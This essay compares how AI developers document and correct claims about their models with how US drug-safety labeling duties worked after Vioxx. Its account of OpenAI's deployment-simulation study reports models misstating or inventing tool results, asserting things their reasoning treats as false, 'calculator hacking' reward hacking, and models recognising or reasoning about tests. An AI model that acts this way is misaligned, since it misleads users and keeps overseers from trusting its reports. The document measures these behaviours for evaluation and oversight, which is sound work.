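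Each discovery also needs a severity grade. The drug study counted only serious events. Without a similar rule, an AI register would give a chess rating the same weight as a chatbot that encourages rash decisions. The register should include problems that developers find themselves, such as the "calculator hacking" that OpenAI reported in GPT-5.1. Otherwise, companies that look for problems but don't disclose them would appear to have none.

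To establish the cause, the entry would need to give the exact prompt, tools, computation and number of attempts, including failed ones, so that others could repeat the test. The developer would also need to state whether it had seen the ability before release, preferably with dated test results, so that researchers could tell whether it had missed the ability or had known about it and left it out.

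Finally, the register should include some measure of use. People will discover more about a model with hundreds of millions of users than about an equally well-documented model with a few thousand, because more people are looking. For telithromycin, FDA staff could compare the number of liver failure cases with the number of prescriptions. The equivalent for AI would be discoveries per billion conversations, but only the developer knows the number of conversations. That rate would still depend on how hard people search, as it does for drugs.

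## Comparing AI documents with the systems that were released

Nobody has built such a register, but a developer can partly make up for this by using its own records to estimate how often its models misbehave. If it also writes down a prediction beforehand, it can later check the prediction's accuracy. Outsiders lack those records, so they can only compare documents with each other or with whatever the developer lets them see.

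### Forecasts checked against real conversations

Williams and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who wanted to catch misbehaviour as rare as 0.003%, call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off just after a message from the user and delete the rest.
2. Have the new, unreleased model write the next reply.
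3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and add any to the list of known ones.
4. Have another model grade every reply, following fixed instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

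The simulation stops after one reply because early experiments with longer exchanges didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

The study tracked 20 behaviours in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026, using GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. Eleven of the behaviours involve harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task when the model hasn't.

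The main test was of GPT-5.4 Thinking. The team registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20, more than six weeks after release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so the final forecasts were blind, but OpenAI didn't have them when it decided to launch. The first set may also have come slightly after the launch. Williams and colleagues say they registered it before the release, but their measurement window opened on March 12, seven days after release, which implies a launch on March 5. The forecasts for earlier models were all retrospective.

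The simplest test of a forecast is whether it correctly predicts if a problem will become more or less common. OpenAI's system cards already include results that can be tested this way, from hard prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. These prompts cover nine of the 20 behaviours, which gives 27 comparisons over three launches. In 13 of them, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the hard prompts 7 (54%). Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

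Hard prompts can mislead because they are very unlike ordinary use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real conversations fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. However, half of the hard prompts' six wrong predictions came from one category, extremist content. No model failed any prompt in that category, so the test predicted neither a rise nor a fall. Without that category, the simulation gets 9 out of 10 predictions right and the hard prompts get 7 out of 10, so the simulation's advantage is much smaller.

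The simulation also predicts specific rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 6.67. Overall, however, the simulation did no better than a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

To compare the two, Williams and colleagues used a standard penalty for wrong probabilities. If a behaviour turns up in K of N replies, a forecast p receives

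penalty = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

The penalty grows quickly when a forecast is far too low. The simulation had a lower penalty than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The results did not support the first registered hypothesis, that the simulation would beat the no-change forecast (p = 0.66).

These are the rates per 100,000 replies for six of the behaviours:

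| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating as fact something its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

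The simulation did best on tool results, correctly forecasting that the rate of misstating or inventing them would triple. It also forecast that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common. These two results nearly cancel out in the overall penalty, and most of the remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking.

OpenAI emphasises the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, because they are the most important to predict. The simulation beat the no-change forecast on 8 of them, but on only 3 of the other 9. Before release, OpenAI doesn't know which behaviours will change this much, so it can't tell when to trust the simulation over the previous model's rate.

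### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what the score was meant to reward. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2. The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of

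35.2 / 1.7 ≈ 21

Based on the simulation, OpenAI would have expected 17 cases per million replies, but it found 352. The simulation's estimate was therefore too low by a factor of about 21, while assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given 110, too low by a factor of 3.2. A system card based on the simulation would have shown the problem falling by about 85% from GPT-5.2, when it had roughly tripled.

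Such an error may arise because users asked GPT-5.4 different things from what they had asked GPT-5.2, or because the simulation differed from the real ChatGPT. To separate these explanations, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which removed the difference in users' requests. The largest errors remained, which suggests that the simulation caused them. With a perfect copy of ChatGPT's set-up, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. If they are right, OpenAI's forecasts for later models should have no errors as large as a factor of 21.

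The team also registered a hypothesis that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003% of replies. Their audit of real conversations found none, but this is weak evidence that the simulation can find new problems, because there was apparently nothing new to find. Better evidence comes from running the audit on a simulated launch of GPT-5.1, which turned up calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have caught the behaviour before release. But that is only one behaviour, it was relatively common, and OpenAI already knew about it when the team ran the audit.

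### What replayed conversations can and cannot reveal

Replaying real conversations seems to solve the problem of models recognising tests. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all conventional tests, but it took only 5.1% of replayed conversations for tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. Williams and colleagues also searched the model's reasoning for "metagaming", meaning thoughts about how its work might be checked or scored. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of replayed ones, and between 0.84% and 76% of conventional tests, depending on the group of tests.

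GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in this comparison, but in a real forecast an older model has written the earlier replies, and the new model might detect that they don't sound like its own.

Agents are harder to replay because they use tools that act on the world. An unreleased model with live tools could do the damage that the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI had another model simulate each tool's results, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. A third model tried to pick out the real session from a pair. At first it chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI let the simulator consult the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance.

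The method measures behaviours and would reveal few new abilities. It replays conversations people had with an older model, and what they asked depended partly on what they thought that model could do. These conversations are unlikely to include the prompt that led GPT-5.4 Pro to a proof, and none of the 20 grading instructions would have flagged a proof. The study also left out conversations with attached files, so it presumably contained none of the photographs that users asked o3 to locate. According to OpenAI, the method also can't measure behaviours that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages.

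OpenAI chose the behaviours, wrote the grading instructions and owns the data, so outsiders can't repeat the main result. But it also published a hypothesis that failed and corrected two mistakes that had made its method look better. One was a transcription error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The other made the forecasts from hard prompts look worse than they were. After the corrections, the simulation's rates beat those forecasts on six of nine behaviours, down from eight.

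Outsiders can run a less accurate version of the study using public data. OpenAI repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that researchers gathered in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to ChatGPT in return for their transcripts. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data. Tests using the public conversations correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time. Companies usually hide their models' reasoning from outsiders. Hiding it from the grader raised the error for the dishonest behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI also cautions that volunteered chats may not represent more sensitive uses.

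### Which o1 did the system card describe?

A forecast can be checked only if it is about the model that is released. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, the system card showed lower scores on several tests for o1 than for o1-preview, the trial version it replaced. The analyst Dylan Patel publicly asked what OpenAI had done to make it worse.

In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz recounts an explanation from an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon. Roon said that some of the tests had used an earlier snapshot of the model (a "checkpoint") that was worse at following instructions, and that the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way". He said OpenAI had not rerun the tests because progress was so fast that the company had to write more and more system cards, and because these tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous rather than to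 show off its abilities.

Mowshowitz thought this made matters worse, because running tests on a weaker model defeats the purpose if they are meant to show that a model is safe to release. He also complained that the card did not say which results came from which version, and that OpenAI published nothing comparable on o1 pro, a version that uses more computation. On December 11 he asked OpenAI which parts applied to the released model, and two days later he had received no substantive answer.

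A later version of OpenAI's o1 system card distinguishes between two snapshots of the model, a near-final one and the one released on December 5. OpenAI ran its main safety tests, such as those for disallowed content and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), on the released snapshot. It tested for dangerous abilities on the near-final one, which outside testers also used. OpenAI held that the two shared the same base model, that the later training had improved how well o1 followed instructions and formats, and that the earlier results still applied.

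Mowshowitz was therefore wrong to suspect that almost none of the card was about the released o1. But the part on dangerous abilities, which mattered most to his argument, did describe a different and probably weaker version than the one customers received.

How well a model follows instructions can decide whether it passes a test. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, was one of the outside groups with results in the card, and it estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, for instance because the model used its tools incorrectly. A model that is better at following formats could pass some of those tests without being more intelligent. Since the card doesn't give both snapshots' scores on the dangerous-ability tests, readers can't tell how much difference this made. OpenAI's usual caveat about lower bounds did not cover this problem, because that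 caveat concerned better ways of testing the same model.

### Anthropic's August risk report

A document can describe the right model and still leave out how uncertain its developer is. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 ran to 186 pages and covered February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One section covered how much Anthropic's models were speeding up its own research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarised that section for the public, reporting that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production software, and that research was significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast.

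The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in its assessment of Anthropic.

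METR read a private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

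Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with its best estimate. But most readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean the company was comfortably below the threshold, when Anthropic privately thought it might have crossed it. Giving a range would have prevented this misunderstanding without revealing anything about how Anthropic does its research.

The understatement made less difference to the report's conclusion about danger. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but disagreed about the warning threshold, which they thought those models had plausibly crossed.

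On the same day, METR published a larger study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Most of the team thought that by October the company was making progress on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate applies to a later date than the August figure and measures how fast models improve rather than how much AI helps the researchers, so it doesn't prove the August figure wrong.

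Part of METR's evidence was a score that combines many benchmarks. It had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval doesn't account for the choice of statistical model, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The result also depends on which AI models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models had put the figure at about 1.7, and that adding recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Someone applying the same method to only the public models would have had a lower estimate.

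Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. In a response quoted by Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them by saying the removed material was commercially sensitive. His quoted response does not address the wording of the August report.

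Anthropic's public position changed quickly after that. At the start of November, it had said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Some of the shift since August reflects real improvement in the models, so not all of it can be counted as correcting an error.

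Outside review has also led to changes in Anthropic's documents. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, then a second version sent by Anthropic on March 3. It expected the public report to follow the second version. In May, METR (2026) again published two reviews, this time of the research section of Anthropic's February risk report, because it expected changes to the public text. Anthropic can also correct itself in its regular reports. As ai.rud.is points out, Anthropic retroactively revised a rating for known chemical and biological weapons in the August edition, after finding that one of its classifiers (software that screens for dangerous content) had had a gap for eleven months.

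### Audits of many model cards

OpenAI and Anthropic publish so much about their models that outsiders can argue about single sentences. Most models come with far less documentation. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on all 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. About 67% had a model card. The median card was 238 words long, and the shortest was 11 characters.

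*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight foundation models on the same site in January 2026 and found cards for 498. Of the 500 models, 376 (75.2%) had fields specifically about safety, and 106 had a policy on acceptable uses.

Within that group, a model's popularity, measured by downloads, explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its card covered safety. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google used more safety-related terms than cards for Alibaba's Qwen models.

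Chae and colleagues measured coverage by searching for keywords, which is generous to the developers because a card can contain a keyword without reporting a test. The documentation for 256 of the models contained at least one term related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Many safety sections contained only general disclaimers, for instance that the model might generate harmful content, and didn't explain how anyone had tested the model or when it had failed. Cards also rarely disclosed whether a developer had trained a model on the output of another company's model, so users can't tell where a model's behaviour came from.

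The *AI Transparency Atlas* compared 100 model cards from Hugging Face and found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. More than 90% of the cards described the model's architecture, but only about 65% mentioned a safety evaluation, often superficially. It then scored the public documentation of 50 models, giving the most weight to safety. Leading developers such as Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, and most others scored below 60%. Models lost the most points for missing information on deception, hallucinations and child safety.

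Three language models scored the documentation by majority vote, for less than $3 in total. They scored whether it covered a subject in detail, and did not test the documented models to check its accuracy. The original o1 card could have scored well on this scale because its section on dangerous abilities was long and detailed.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies instead of individual cards. Its 2024 edition used information that the companies supplied. The *AI Transparency Atlas* contrasts this with its own reliance on public sources. In the 2025 edition, the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100. The index had also changed some questions and added companies, so the drop doesn't mean that every company became more secretive. Companies disclosed especially little about how people used their models after release.

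None of these studies measures how often developers revise their cards. The *AI Transparency Atlas* says that documents don't keep up with models, which fits the individual cases, but its scores reflect only what the documentation contained when software scored it. A record of the model's successive versions was worth only 1 point out of 100.

Laufer and colleagues come closest, because they traced which models people had made from which others. One IBM model, granite-3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. As people retrain a model and publish the result, the model cards tend to get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Someone who downloads a distant descendant may therefore get a card with little information about the changes several people have made to the model. But these are new cards for new models, and because the study was a snapshot, it can't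 show whether anyone later corrected the original card.

Researchers could measure revision directly, at least for models with published weights. Hugging Face keeps the edit history of its model cards, so researchers could take every model released in a given month, count the edits to its card over the next two years, and separate corrections about abilities or behaviours from typo fixes and new links. For models that run only on a company's servers, they would need the release-day copies that a register would keep.

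A proposal by Sidhpurwala and colleagues would make corrections easier to count. Each safety hazard would get its own identification number, as security flaws in ordinary software already do, and the system card would list the hazards the developer had fixed. The list could include calculator hacking or the flattery in GPT-4o. It would probably leave out o3's skill with photographs and GPT-5.4 Pro's proof, because a developer has no reason to record a useful new ability as a hazard.

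## Which update duties worked in medicine

Researchers know much more about corrections to drug labels than about corrections to AI documents. Congress strengthened the duties on drug companies in 2007, after a scandal over Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Researchers can therefore compare the years before and after the change.

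### Vioxx and the 2007 Act

The FDA approved Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. It appealed mainly because it seemed gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004) reports that about 5,000 patients took it before approval, with no increase in heart attacks or strokes. But in testimony printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004), FDA scientist David Graham said an early Merck study had found nearly seven times the risk of a heart attack, and that the original label didn't mention heart attacks.

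Stronger evidence came from VIGOR, a trial that Merck ran after approval to look for ulcers and bleeding. Kweder (2004), a senior FDA official, writes that about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either a high dose of Vioxx (50 mg) or an older painkiller, naproxen. Heart attacks affected 0.5% of the Vioxx group and 0.1% of the naproxen group, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* If the groups were equal in size, that is about 20 heart attacks compared with 4.

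Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial couldn't settle the question because it had no placebo group, since giving people a placebo would have left their pain untreated. But naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks to explain the whole difference in heart attacks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1999 | FDA approves Vioxx |
| March 2000 | Merck completes VIGOR |
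| June 2000 | FDA receives the results |
| February 2001 | FDA's outside advisers discuss them, and talks about the label begin |
| April 11, 2002 | The label changes |
| September 30, 2004 | Merck withdraws Vioxx worldwide |
| September 27, 2007 | The President signs the FDA Amendments Act |
| March 25, 2008 | The FDA's new powers take effect |

The label changed 22 months after the FDA received the results. Kweder explained at a March 2005 hearing, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 109-67*, that the FDA could not dictate a label's wording. It had to negotiate with the company, and each side rejected many of the other's proposals. KFF Health News' *FDA Asks Congress for More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels* dates the start of the talks to February 2001, so the talks lasted about 14 months. A power to dictate the wording would not have shortened the eight months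 before they began.

Merck kept promoting the drug during the talks. In September 2001 the FDA sent the company a warning letter, quoted by CBS News, about a campaign that "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings". The eventual label described the heart attacks in its Precautions and other sections, and advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose. Graham complained that the risk was not under Warnings.

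Vioxx was probably an unusually slow case. Kweder told the senators that most label changes took only a few exchanges. Telithromycin's label changed in June 2006, a month after FDA staff recommended a stronger warning and before the FDA could order such a change. A drug industry spokesman called the FDA's authority over labels adequate, and Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA official, said the agency didn't use its existing authority very well. But the FDA wrote in 2013 that label negotiations before the Act had been "often protracted".

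Evidence from APPROVe, a trial to find out whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, ended the dispute. Merck had begun enrolling patients in 2000. After 18 months of treatment, patients on Vioxx began to have more heart attacks and strokes than those on a placebo, so naproxen could not explain the difference. Merck told the FDA on September 28, 2004, that it would withdraw the drug, and announced the withdrawal two days later.

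In her written statement that November, Kweder credited the outcome to the FDA's "vigilance in requiring these long-term outcome trials". Four months later she told the Senate that the FDA had no authority to make a company run a particular trial, though it could usually persuade one. Congress gave the FDA both of the powers it lacked in 2007.

### What US companies must do

The oldest duties concern reporting. When a company learns of a serious side effect that is not on the label, it must tell the FDA within 15 days. In 2005 the FDA was receiving about 400,000 spontaneous reports a year, most of them through companies.

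The 15-day deadline starts only when somebody tells the company about a reaction. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, a study of whether British medical records could have revealed the heart risk of rofecoxib (Vioxx) sooner, cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported. It adds that spontaneous reports are poor at revealing increases in common illnesses. A doctor is unlikely to suspect a painkiller when an elderly patient has a heart attack, but much more likely to suspect an antibiotic when a healthy person develops liver failure four days after starting it. This is one reason that spontaneous reports revealed telithromycin's liver risk, while the heart risk of Vioxx emerged from trials.

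Companies must also send periodic reports that bring together everything they know about a drug's safety, including other people's studies. These are usually due quarterly for the drug's first three years on the market and annually after that. The whole dispute over Vioxx's label fell within those three years, so Merck owed the FDA a report every quarter while the two sides argued, but the delay had little to do with missing information.

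The European Union's equivalent is the periodic benefit-risk evaluation report. The company has to judge, from all the evidence so far, whether the drug's benefits still outweigh its risks. By default it files a report every six months for the first two years on sale, yearly for the next two, and every three years after that. Regulators can change the label after assessing the report. It is hard to say whether this leads to better labels than the US reports do, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

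Under a US procedure called "changes being effected", a drug company can start using a stronger warning as soon as it sends the change to the FDA, which reviews it afterwards. According to a 2019 FDA staff manual, companies can still do this when they learn of a problem themselves. In principle, Merck could have added a warning to Vioxx's label this way while the talks continued. The procedure means companies don't have to wait for the FDA, but it doesn't make a reluctant company add a warning.

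The 2007 Act added the other two powers. One lets the FDA require a study of an approved drug, which it could previously do only in special circumstances, such as when a drug had accelerated approval or lacked data on children. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* (Wallach, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that about 90% of post-approval studies between 1990 and 2004 were ones that companies had agreed to do but were not required to.

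FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* lists three purposes for which the agency can require a company to study a drug after approval. The study can assess a known serious risk, assess signals of a serious risk, or look for an unexpected serious risk that the data suggest is possible. The FDA can't require an open-ended search for unknown risks. FDA's *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2019) adds that the agency must first find that side-effect reports and its own monitoring of medical records would not be enough. To require a clinical trial, it must also find that a cheaper kind of study would not answer the question. The company then agrees to a timetable and reports on its progress every year. If it falls behind without good cause, the FDA can fine it or treat the drug as misbranded, which can stop its sale across state lines.

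The other new power is to order a change to a label. FDA's *Safety Labeling Change Orders* sets out the procedure:

1. The FDA tells the company that the label should include new safety information.
2. The company has 30 days to submit new wording or explain in writing why no change is needed.
3. If the FDA disagrees with the response, the two sides have 30 days to discuss it, unless the FDA extends the period.
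4. The FDA then has 15 days to approve wording that both sides accept or to order the change.

The fixed periods add up to

30 + 30 + 15 = 75 days

The FDA also needs time to review the company's response, but the process should still be far shorter than the 14 months of talks over Vioxx. But the countdown starts only when the FDA sends its first letter, and the law doesn't limit how long the agency can take to decide that one is needed. With telithromycin, nearly all the time was spent reaching that decision.

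The definition of new safety information is broad. According to FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), a draft guide for companies, it can come from a new analysis of old data, so the FDA doesn't have to wait for more patients to be harmed. But the risk must be serious, and companies handle minor side effects through the ordinary procedures.

The FDA lists 70 such orders between July 2008 and March 2026, only six of them since the start of 2018. Either companies usually give way because they expect an order, or the FDA seldom insists on a change. The list doesn't show which, because it leaves out the letters that companies complied with. It also doesn't distinguish orders issued after a disagreement from those issued because a company never replied.

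### Whether warnings came sooner after the Act

*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions Before and After* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to measure the Act's effect. The study followed all 560 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019 until the end of 2024, for a median of 12.1 years. The FDA approved 164 of them before its new powers took effect on March 25, 2008, and 396 after. The outcome was the time to a drug's first safety action (a withdrawal, an added boxed warning or a safety communication, as in the study of 222 drugs).

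The main result is a *time ratio*. If the Act's time ratio is R, then

time to first action after the Act = R × time to first action before it

for otherwise similar drugs. A ratio of 0.5 would mean that actions came in half the time. Statisticians usually estimate such a ratio by fitting the logarithm of the time,

ln T = b₀ + b₁x + (effects of other characteristics) + random variation

where x is 1 for drugs approved after the Act and 0 for the rest, and R = e^(b₁). This method can also use the drugs that had no safety action by the end of the study. For those, T is longer than the time for which the researchers followed them.

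The estimated ratio was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 1.07 (P = 0.07). If a certain share of the older drugs had a first safety action within ten years, the estimate implies that the same share of similar newer drugs would have one within four years, with an interval from 1.5 to 10.7 years. The difference was not statistically significant, because the interval includes a ratio of 1, meaning no change. But most of the interval lies below 1 and some of it represents very large improvements, so the result does not show that the Act had no effect. There were too few safety actions to tell whether it did.

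The raw counts fit less well with an improvement. Within five years of approval, 34 of the 164 older drugs had a safety action (20.7%), compared with 57 of the 396 newer ones (14.4%). Actions were somewhat rarer after the Act (rate ratio 0.69, interval 0.47 to 1.02), though this difference was not significant either. The time ratio falls below 1 only after adjusting for the kinds of drug and how the FDA reviewed them, so it depends on how well that adjustment worked.

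One difference was clearly significant. Among drugs with an action in their first five years, the median time to that action fell from 3.1 years before the Act to 1.8 years after it (P = 0.004). These medians can mislead because they leave out drugs that had no action in that period. If five drugs received their first warnings after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 years, the median would be 3. If the last two had never received a warning, the median would be 2, even though no warning came sooner.

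The quartiles of these times, which Doernberg and colleagues also report, allow a rough check. Half of the older drugs with an action had it by 3.1 years, or about 10% of all the older drugs. Three-quarters of the newer drugs with an action had it by 2.5 years, or about 11% of all the newer drugs. After the Act, the first tenth of drugs therefore received their warnings about seven months sooner. Later warnings also became rarer, which pulled the median down further. So warnings probably did come sooner, but by less than the median's drop from 3.1 to 1.8 years suggests.

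Even the genuine part of the improvement can't confidently be credited to the Act, because the mix of new drugs and the tools for searching medical records also changed over these two decades. The outcome also measures FDA actions rather than harm to patients. If the agency became more willing to issue public notices, warnings would come sooner even if nobody found the risks faster. Fewer late warnings could mean that companies now launch drugs with better labels, or that the FDA is missing problems.

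The same caution applies to the finding that seems to favour required studies. In a separate analysis of 260 drugs approved after October 2013, those for which the FDA had required a study at approval had their first safety actions in about a third of the time the others took (time ratio 0.35, interval 0.15 to 0.80). But the FDA requires studies of drugs it is already worried about, so the earlier actions may reflect the drugs' risks rather than the effect of the studies.

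Timing is another reason for doubt. Trials that the FDA required under the Act took a median of 690 days (about 1.9 years) to produce results. Among drugs with an action in their first five years, the median time to that action was 1.8 years. In many cases, the FDA must have acted before a required trial could have produced results.

Other characteristics had even larger ratios in the same analysis. Drugs with "breakthrough" status, which the FDA gives to especially promising treatments for serious diseases, had their first action in a tenth of the time. Orphan drugs took more than eight times as long, but this doesn't mean they are eight times as safe. They may have taken longer because a rare disease has few patients in whom a problem could show up.

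### What the required studies found

It is uncertain whether required studies speed up warnings, but there is good evidence that they change labels. Choi, Etchey and colleagues (2024), in *A descriptive analysis of postmarketing requirement studies and clinical trials*, examined all 1,079 studies that the FDA required under the Act from 2013 to 2019. Companies had completed 339 of them to the FDA's satisfaction, and 180 of those (53%) led to a change in the label.

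An earlier count gave a similar result. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA is Issuing More Postmarketing Requirements, but Challenges with Oversight Persist* (2016) looked at 108 required studies that companies completed in the 2014 financial year, and found that 58 had led the FDA to ask for action. This group included studies required under older laws, many of them in children. The actions were 32 changes to safety information, 27 changes to information about how well the drug worked, one further study and one change to a safety programme. So at most 30% of the completed studies changed the label's safety information.

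A required study can also show that a warning should come off a label. One such trial led the FDA to remove varenicline's boxed warning. Removing a mistaken warning makes a label more accurate, just as adding a missing one does. The studies that changed nothing may also have been worthwhile, since some of them will have shown that a suspected risk wasn't real.

The 53% is a share of completed studies only. When Choi and colleagues did their count, 639 of the 1,079 required studies were still open, and only one in six of the total had changed a label. The median times, 690 days for trials and 483 days for other studies, also cover only studies with results. The slowest studies are missing, so the typical time for a required study will eventually prove longer.

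The FDA imposed 73% of these study requirements on the day it approved the drug, mostly because reviewers had already noticed something worrying. Required studies are therefore best for investigating known concerns. An unsuspected side effect must be found another way before the FDA can ask for a study of it.

### The dispute over late studies

A required study is of little use if the company never finishes it. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2017, Woloshin and colleagues examined postmarketing studies dating from 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, companies had completed 54% of them and had not started 20%, while another 25% were delayed or still under way. *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies* (Mezher, 2017) describes their argument and the reply FDA officials published alongside it.

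The officials objected that Woloshin and colleagues had mixed required studies with voluntary ones. The 20% also included studies that a company had ended early or that the FDA had decided it no longer needed, and some of those might well have started. By the FDA's count, 88% of required studies were on schedule in 2015, as were 89% of those required under the 2007 Act.

The inspector general's figures are closer to the FDA's. Of the 1,256 studies that the agency required from the 2008 to the 2014 financial year, only 90 (7%) were behind schedule in 2014. But 422 of the 1,256 had not started and weren't yet due to, and the FDA counts such studies as on schedule. Without them, the share behind schedule rises to

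90 / (1,256 − 422) ≈ 11%

The two sides were mostly answering different questions. The FDA counted the companies that had missed a deadline, while Woloshin and colleagues counted the studies that had produced an answer. A study due to finish in eight years can be on schedule and still give doctors no results for most of that time. The FDA's figure is a fairer measure of whether companies obey the law, but the share of completed studies is more useful for judging how quickly labels improve. That share should leave out studies that the FDA cancelled for good reason. The inspector general's data included 140 of those, of which 55 had proved impracticable and 49 had been replaced by another study.

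Both the drug companies' reports and the FDA's own records had gaps. According to the inspector general, 46 of the 239 annual progress reports for 2014 didn't give the identification number of the study they described. The FDA's database could not alert staff when a report was overdue, so some staff kept their own lists. The FDA had not updated the status of 63 of 825 open studies in the past year, including three it had not updated since 2010.

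The FDA enforced these duties gently. Of the 90 late studies, 24 were between three and five years behind. Over the seven years, the FDA sent one warning letter, in February 2012, after writing to the company seven times in almost two years. This was probably the letter Mezher found, which went to Merck about two diabetes drugs. By September 2017, ten years after the Act, the FDA had not fined anyone for failing to carry out a required study.

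*FDA's Unimproved Enforcement of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* extended the comparison to studies dating from 2011 to 2014 and concluded that the FDA's oversight had not improved since 2010. Part of its evidence is weak. The share of required studies finished or cancelled fell from 72.6% for those dating from 2011 to 52% for those dating from 2014, but the newer studies had had three fewer years to finish.

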